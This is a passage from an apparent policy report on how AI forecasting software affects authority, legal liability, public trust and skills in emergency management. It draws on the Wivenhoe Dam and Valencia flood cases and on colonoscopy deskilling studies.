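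Neither reply removes the need for Green's evidence. Article 14 requires that people be able to override the system, but not that anyone check whether their overrides help, so an agency could comply fully with staff who are wrong nine times in ten. The democratic half of Green's proposal is harder to apply to emergency management. A county of 8,000 people with one part-time manager will not hold public hearings on each product, so a state would have to do the testing and publish the results. But the public can decide the threshold, and a county could put that question to an open meeting in one evening.

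### When officials can be sued

American emergency managers face less risk of having to pay damages than many of them may think. Federal law generally bars claims over a federal agency's discretionary decisions, and the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law, repeats this protection for disaster work. In Texas, a claim over 911 service can proceed only if the employee's action broke a statute or ordinance. Texas law also generally treats a suit against a public employee over official work as a suit against the employer.

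The legal protection for discretion may not cover an official who departs from an agreed trigger. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that federal immunity does not cover an employee who departs from a course of action that a statute, regulation or policy specifically prescribes, because that employee had no choice to make. States have their own versions of the doctrine. If a county's rule is "evacuate at 10%" and an official waits at 15%, a court that reasoned the same way could find that the official had no discretion to protect.

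A cautious lawyer would prefer a trigger that says "consider evacuating", which protects the manager legally but does little for the town. A better rule would list the permitted grounds for an override, such as a checkable fact that the software lacks, and leave the manager to judge whether those grounds exist. Nobody can be sure that a court would accept this, but vague wording is certain to bring back, during the emergency, the argument that the trigger was meant to avoid.

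### Wivenhoe Dam

Two disasters show how courts and investigators treat officials who had a forecast and did not act on it in time. The information came from meteorologists, gauges and conventional flood models rather than modern AI, but the disputes were over who should have relied on what.

Wivenhoe Dam, upstream of Brisbane in Queensland, Australia, stores drinking water and holds back floods. In January 2011, heavy rain filled it faster than the operators released water. They then had to make very large releases to protect the dam, and the river flooded thousands of properties in Brisbane and Ipswich. Four engineers shared the flood operations. Under their manual, the release strategy depended on the predicted lake level. As that level rose, the priority moved from keeping rural bridges open to protecting the city and finally the dam itself. The engineers were supposed to predict the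 level using the best available forecasts of rain and streamflow. They ran their models with and without the forecast rain, but based their releases largely on rain that had already fallen.

Many managers would recognise the engineers' reasoning. Rain forecasts for a single river basin are often wrong, and releasing water for a storm that goes elsewhere cuts off bridges needlessly. In this report's terms, the engineers gave measured rain priority over an algorithmic recommendation, or at least over a forecast that a written procedure required them to use.

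More than 6,000 people sued the State of Queensland and two state-owned water companies, SunWater and the dam's operator, Seqwater. In November 2019, Justice Robert Beech-Jones of the New South Wales Supreme Court found that the engineers had been negligent. He held that they had not used rainfall forecasts as the manual required and should have released more water earlier. He put half of the liability on Seqwater, 30% on SunWater and 20% on the state. SunWater and the state settled for A$440 million.

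Seqwater appealed, and in September 2021 the New South Wales Court of Appeal unanimously overturned the judgment against it. The court held that departing from the manual did not alone prove a lack of reasonable care. The engineers' conduct had to be judged against competent professional practice, and Queensland's liability statute gives weight to what respected practitioners widely accept. The appeal established only that the plaintiffs had not proved negligence against Seqwater, not that holding the water back was the best decision.

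A standard based on professional practice protects people who do what their colleagues do. In 2011, that helped engineers who were wary of rainfall forecasts. If dam operators come to rely on AI forecasts, the same standard will protect those who follow the software and expose anyone who overrides it, even someone who has noticed something real. The standard will lag behind the evidence, whether that evidence supports the software or counts against it. A county's only emergency manager may also find it hard to say what the accepted practice is.

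The engineers' employers faced the claim for damages, but the three engineers nearest the gates were personally under suspicion for several months. In March 2012, a state commission of inquiry questioned their account of which strategy they had been using and referred them to Queensland's crime and misconduct body, which cleared them later that year. A record made at the time of each strategy, with the forecast behind it, would have answered most of the commission's question.

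### The late alert in Valencia

On 29 October 2024, floods killed about 230 people in the Spanish province of Valencia. The national weather agency had issued a red warning, its highest level, at about 7:30 that morning. The regional government, which is responsible for civil protection, sent an alert to mobile phones at 8:11 p.m., after water had swept through several towns.

Officials had the forecast, and the University of Valencia had cancelled the day's classes because of it. But the regional government said it lacked information about the river. The public authority for the Júcar river basin had reported a high flow in the Poyo ravine around midday, then falling figures through the afternoon. Its next email about the ravine came at 6:43 p.m. and gave a flow of 1,686 cubic metres per second, more than six times the midday figure. Carlos Mazón, the regional president, called the gap an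 information blackout. The river authority replied that its gauge readings had been available online the whole time.

The gap produced a human version of automation bias. Officials who had received falling figures by email seem to have taken the silence afterwards to mean that the figures were still falling. Whoever arranged for the readings to arrive by email, when a person at the river authority chose to send them, had shaped what the crisis meeting would know. The regional government kept the formal right to send the alert throughout, but the real authority lay with the holder of the information.

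That does not excuse the people who had the right to decide. A message telling residents to go upstairs does little harm compared with the deaths it might prevent, so by the cost-loss rule even a small chance of flooding would have justified sending it. A red warning was surely enough, without knowing the ravine's exact flow. In March 2025, an investigating judge in the town of Catarroja named the region's former interior minister and its former emergencies secretary as suspects in a negligent homicide case. The judge considered the alert late and its content mistaken. Mazón, who had been at a long lunch for much of that afternoon, announced his resignation in November 2025.

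Blame in Valencia fell on politicians rather than on the operators who would have typed the message, the reverse of what Elish describes. One likely reason is that the delay was long and it was clear who held formal power. If software had proposed the alert at noon, the failure to send it would have been more glaring, but the message might still not have gone out unless someone had decided beforehand that it would be sent by default.

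### Whose warning people believe

Officials need residents to believe their warnings, and residents can now get warnings that no official has approved. *Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* reports two online experiments with 599 residents of China. People trusted warnings from the government more than warnings from an AI system. When both sources agreed, people trusted the warnings even more and were more willing to protect themselves. When the two conflicted, people thought about how much they might regret a wrong choice and tended to follow the more severe warning.

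That last result limits an emergency manager's authority to override an algorithm when the manager wants people to wait. If a public app shows red for the river town, many residents may leave by whatever roads they choose, even if the manager has good reason to wait. If the app shows nothing and the manager orders an evacuation, residents will probably follow the manager's warning because it is the more severe one. These were stated intentions in an online study, though, and trust in government varies widely between countries. People facing a real night drive with children may choose differently.

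Conflicting official warnings cause trouble even when no software is involved. Grist reports that in 2016, two neighbouring California counties responded differently to the same wildfire, one calling a "voluntary" evacuation and the other a "mandatory" one. A shared model might help neighbours to agree, but they would all be wrong together when it failed.

People may object to official warnings written by AI. Ginny Katz, whose consultancy HazAdapt advises disaster officials on technology, told Grist that people trust what seems authentic and caring, and that AI-generated content "does not feel authentic". In Syracuse, New York, a public employees' union sued the local government for using an AI service to answer non-emergency calls to 911. Experts told Grist that it is too early to say how AI-written material affects trust in government. An agency that can draft an alert in seconds may also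 send too many and teach people to ignore them.

An agency can disclose the software's role in a warning without making the message longer. The alert can give the county's name and an instruction, and link to a page with the forecast, the threshold and the name of the official who made the decision. Residents would then know whom to question afterward, and the official would know to expect their questions.

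## What happens to skills, training and staffing

An official who is accountable for an evacuation needs to understand the forecast behind it. Emergency software could make people who understand forecasts more valuable to a county, or it could lead the county to think it can manage without them. Economists who study automation think the outcome depends on which tasks the software takes over.

### Two kinds of clerk and a county manager

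Forty years ago, accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did a lot of routine work that computers would soon take over. Since then, accounting clerks' wages have risen by 39% while their numbers have fallen by 32%. Inventory clerks' wages have fallen by 13% while their numbers have grown by 175%. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) explain the difference by the work that remained. Software took over accounting clerks' filing and simple arithmetic and left them the difficult reconciliations, so fewer people qualified for the job and those who did earned more. It also took over inventory clerks' tracking and pricing calculations and left them counting and stocking, which many more people could do.

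Autor and Thompson's *Expertise* (2025), the journal article behind the essay, found the same pattern across 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018. They rated each task by how specialised the words in its official description were, then compared the tasks listed in 1977 with those listed in 2018. Occupations whose tasks came to demand more expertise tended to pay more and employ fewer people. The study covered pay and employment, so it bears on authority only indirectly, by showing how software changes who is qualified for a job.

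Emergency managers have plenty of routine work to give up. Greenberg and Anderson's participants described long hours spent on grants, budgets and email, and one city official called this time "relatively disproportionate" to the time left for core work. The table shows a hypothetical 40-hour week for a county manager, assuming that everything except the paperwork takes expertise.

| Task | Hours now | Software does most of the paperwork | Software does the monitoring and planning |
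|---|---|---|---|
| Grants, budgets and email | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| Watching forecasts and gauges | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Writing and revising plans | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Working with fire chiefs, hospitals and elected officials | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Share of the week that takes expertise | 50% | 80% | 29% |

The manager's job changes like the accounting clerk's if software does the paperwork, and like the inventory clerk's if software does the monitoring and planning. In the second case, a county commissioner might reasonably ask why the job needs an experienced person.

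The market leans towards the second outcome, since most of the response products that RAND's researchers counted deal with situational awareness, coordination or decision support. Greenberg and Anderson's participants also named help with situational awareness as the most valuable use of AI. But much of what managers call situational awareness is clerical. One county official complained of still "hand jamming that information" in 2026. A product may copy gauge readings between screens, which takes little skill, without detecting that a gauge has stopped reporting, which takes a good deal.

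Autor and Thompson's model also assumes that nobody needs a skill once a machine does the task, which doesn't hold if the county expects its manager to override the software when it is wrong. A manager who no longer reads the gauges still has to know when a forecast based on them looks odd, which is harder than reading them. The county can drop that expectation and hire somebody less expert, but the manager's right to override the software would then be of very little use.

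### Reading a probability

Anyone who checks a forecast has to understand what its probability means, and the same skill helps people judge how much to trust their own experience. The river-town manager has seen twenty winters without a flood. If the chance of a flood were 5% every winter, twenty winters without one would still happen 36% of the time, and at 10%, this would happen 12% of the time. The manager's record is therefore weak evidence that the river is safe, and a manager who can't do this calculation may rely far too heavily on such a record when disagreeing with the software's forecast.

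In *Informational Determinants of Large-area Hurricane Evacuations*, Dormady (2022) tested how much *numeracy*, here meaning the ability to use probability and statistics in practical decisions, matters in ordering evacuations. The two experiments involved 81 emergency managers and other public safety officials, mostly from coastal states, and 227 students, according to Arenschield's *Officials Leading Hurricane Response Need 'Risk Literacy'*, the university's account of the research. Participants took a numeracy test, then followed an approaching hurricane through the National Hurricane Center's advisories and decided whether to evacuate, when, and which areas. The storm was Hurricane Rita, which struck near the border of Texas and Louisiana in 2005, but the researchers didn't tell the participants that. Because the researchers knew where Rita had gone, they could compare each evacuation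 order with the area the storm affected.

The researchers also randomly varied how much forecast information each person saw. People who saw the most complete set, including wind speeds and possible alternative tracks, were more likely to call an early evacuation and gave residents between 16.6 and 22.8 more hours to leave. Because the assignment was random, the extra information probably caused the difference.

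More numerate managers were almost twice as likely as less numerate managers to give coastal communities extra time, and they gave 8.8 hours more. Participants also knowingly ordered out more people than the storm threatened, and numeracy cut this excess by more than half. General caution can't easily explain both results, since a manager who was merely more cautious would have evacuated people earlier but also moved more of them. Less numerate people tended to avoid probabilistic forecast information, such as the forecast cone, so they made the decision with less of the evidence.

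The researchers couldn't assign numeracy at random, though. Numerate officials may also have had more education or worked in better-staffed offices, so a course in probability might not gain a county the full 8.8 hours. A single storm is also a narrow test, because whether leaving early looks wise depends on whether the hurricane arrives. Still, Dormady thinks emergency managers lack "the right training in probability and risk" rather than mathematical ability.

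The participants worked from forecasts and had no software telling them what to do. Numeracy would help them much less with a product that displays only "evacuate", because they would have no probability to reason about. A county that pays for numeracy training should therefore also insist on seeing the probability.

### Do people lose skills they stop using?

Greenberg and Anderson's participants feared a loss of knowledge. The most direct evidence about such a loss concerns doctors who perform colonoscopies to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

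In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI for spotting growths in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

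The estimated drop is six percentage points, but the true figure could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5, and AI may not have caused all of it. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers the missing times important and suspects that the two groups of patients still differed after the statistical adjustments. The detection rate fell most at the clinics where it had been highest, which can happen by chance when an unusually good period ends. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

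A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured how often they found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more. The six experienced doctors found such growths in 28.3% of patients before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, that final rate was not clearly higher than their starting rate.

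A study of thirteen doctors is too small to rule out a moderate loss. By a rough calculation, the result for the experienced group is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors also gained practice during the study, which could have hidden some loss. The same problem affects a three-year Japanese study in which detection without AI held steady. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* presents that study as reassuring, but Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors' skills change over three years anyway.

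Pedersen and colleagues think the Polish and Norwegian results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Doctors may become less attentive while they expect help and recover when the help is gone for good.

If that is right, the Polish result is the more worrying one for emergency managers, because they can lose their software suddenly. A manager has months to get back into practice after the county cancels a software subscription. But if a storm cuts the county's internet connection, the manager must work without the software that night, too soon for skills that take a few months to return.

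All of these studies measured doctors, and colonoscopy is a visual search that a doctor may repeat hundreds of times a year. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, treats the Polish finding as an early signal and concludes that nobody yet knows how large or lasting such losses are. Emergency managers may have less skill to lose in predicting extreme floods, because few have seen one. Their skill comes largely from ordinary wet nights, when they watch the gauges, predict what the river will do and find out by morning whether they were right. If software makes those predictions for them, managers may face an extreme flood with years in the job but little recent practice.

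### Where new managers would learn

A new employee who never does the routine work may also never learn the skill. Autor and Thompson describe this problem among programmers. AI writes boilerplate code for senior engineers, which gives them more time for design, but junior engineers used to earn their place and learn the trade by writing basic code. The same could happen in an emergency management office. An experienced planner saves an afternoon when a chatbot drafts the situation report, but a recruit who has never written one by hand may not know which missing fact should cause alarm. Managers in the Aspen Digital workshops worried about this happening to their junior staff.

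Software can also help beginners learn faster. Autor and Thompson cite research in which an AI assistant helped new customer service agents progress faster towards mastery. The Norwegian trainees, however, did better with the tool but showed no clear gain once it was gone. Customer service agents handle many calls and soon see whether a suggestion worked, a kind of feedback emergency managers seldom get.

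Emergency agencies were losing knowledge before AI arrived. Officials in places of various sizes told Greenberg and Anderson that their agencies keep losing people who know how things work to retirement, burnout and private employers. One said that their jurisdiction had been ready for a particular incident only because somebody had built the capability years earlier. Staff had since trained on it less often, and the people who really understood it dated from "two or three cycles of preparedness ago". The official wanted a "living knowledge base" for training new people.

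A language model that can search old plans and after-action reports might supply some of what veteran staff know. At any hour, a newcomer could ask it for the written procedure for closing a bridge. It couldn't supply what nobody wrote down, such as which rancher will refuse to leave without the horses. To record that, an agency would have to interview its veterans before they retire, and the hours would have to come from the time that software saves on grant work.

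### Exercises, courses and a data specialist

Other professions that can't let beginners practise on the public use structured substitutes, such as medical residencies and flight simulators. Autor and Thompson expect new substitutes to appear where AI removes the early steps of a career. Emergency managers already run exercises, and they could switch the software off partway through some of them, when the players don't expect it.

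An agency should first decide which skills it needs when the software is down. Someone must know what level triggers an evacuation, where the painted gauge on the bridge is, and which deputy can go and check it, but nobody has to be able to run a river model by hand. A county can print this information on one page, and an exercise will show whether the page is out of date.

The same exercise can measure whether managers' skills are declining. The Polish researchers could detect a decline only because they had records from before the AI arrived, and an agency needs a similar baseline. Before it installs flood software, it could give its managers data from 30 past nights and ask them to estimate the chance of a flood on each, then repeat the test with different nights a year later. As with override logs, a state would have to pool many managers' results, because one person's drop from 24 right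 answers to 21 could easily be luck.

Exercises take time to prepare, which is one reason small offices hold few of them. Greenberg and Anderson's participants found it hard to design scenarios that felt like a real incident, and hard to turn the lessons into changes afterwards. One county manager, if given any new resource, would have chosen a full-time person to do both. Participants thought AI could help by writing scenarios, including the knock-on effects that one jurisdiction had no time to rehearse during COVID-19. Software could therefore restore some of the practice it takes away, if staff still have time to run the exercises.

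Greenberg and Anderson report that partners in their initiative are preparing an AI training programme for emergency managers, online and in person, on topics such as the basics of AI, reviewing its output, handling data and common risks. The topics they list do not include probability, though Dormady's results suggest that it should be one of the main topics.

Knowing about AI may not be enough to catch its mistakes. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors trained in AI literacy were still misled by a model's wrong advice. Certification for emergency managers should therefore test what people do with a recommendation as well as what they know about the system. An examiner could present 20 archived cases and make the software's advice wrong in five of them. A candidate who accepted all the advice would get 15 right, enough to reach a 75% pass mark, so the examiner has to count separately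 how many wrong recommendations each candidate caught and how many good ones they rejected.

A larger agency could put a data specialist in its operations centre who knows the conditions in which the software has been tested, which gauges feed it and who set its thresholds. During a storm, while the manager dealt with the mayor and the bus company, the specialist could warn that the forecast had just gone beyond anything in the test data. The job would probably not go to the veteran whose knowledge of the river had become less necessary. Autor and Thompson note that the workers who benefit from new kinds of expertise are usually not those whose expertise has lost its value.

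The post would also shift real authority to the specialist, because the manager and the elected official would both depend on that person's account of what the software can reliably do. An agency can limit this by having the specialist report the forecast's reliability and leave the recommendation to the manager. The manager would still need enough training in numeracy to question the specialist.

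### Agencies with one employee or none

Most of this is out of reach for the majority of American local agencies, which have at most one full-time post. An official who told Greenberg and Anderson "we're never going to get" more administrative staff is unlikely to get a data specialist. A person working alone can't easily test their own judgement in an exercise they wrote themselves, and has no junior colleague to train.

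For these agencies, the realistic alternative to the software may be no second opinion at all. A second opinion can be worth having even from a source that isn't better than the manager. If a manager recognises 70% of dangerous nights, software recognises 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated, a town that acts on either warning will catch 94% of them. But if each gives a false alarm on 10% of safe nights, the town will have false alarms on 19%, so the gain is worthwhile only if missed floods are bad enough compared with needless evacuations. The gain will be smaller if the manager and the software rely on the same rainfall forecast.

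The benefit disappears if the manager reads the software's answer first and agrees with it, because the town then has one opinion again and catches 80%. Writing down an estimate before looking at the screen takes a minute and needs no budget, and a manager working alone has a particular reason to do it.

Software that makes an emergency manager's job easier could be a real improvement where nobody holds the post. Autor and Thompson make this argument about rural health care, where nurses with AI tools might offer diagnoses that now require a specialist who will never move there. Similarly, a part-time fire chief with good flood software could give a small county earlier warning than it has ever had. Experienced managers worry that more people will be able to do their job, but a county with an empty post needs the job to be open to more people.

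That fire chief would have trouble noticing when the software was wrong, however, and would need help from outside the county. A state agency could test the product, set the limits beyond which nobody should rely on it, and run the exercises for groups of counties. It could also employ one data specialist to serve twenty counties, but they would all need the specialist during the same storm. If twelve called at once and each conversation took ten minutes, the last would wait nearly two hours, which is too long if its river can rise in one hour. It would be better for the specialist to hold one call for all the counties and speak individually only with those whose gauge readings differ from the forecast.

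Managers could also pair up with colleagues in another river basin, who are less likely to be dealing with a flood on the same night. The colleague wouldn't know the creek but could ask the manager what number the software gave, what number the manager had in mind before seeing it, and why the two differ.

Greenberg and Anderson's participants mostly didn't expect AI to replace them, because their offices are already so small. The person who sets the budget may see it differently. A county judge who has bought flood software might leave the coordinator's post empty when its holder retires. Formal authority wouldn't change, because the judge could already order evacuations, but there would be nobody left in the building to tell the judge, for example, that the channel was dredged last summer.
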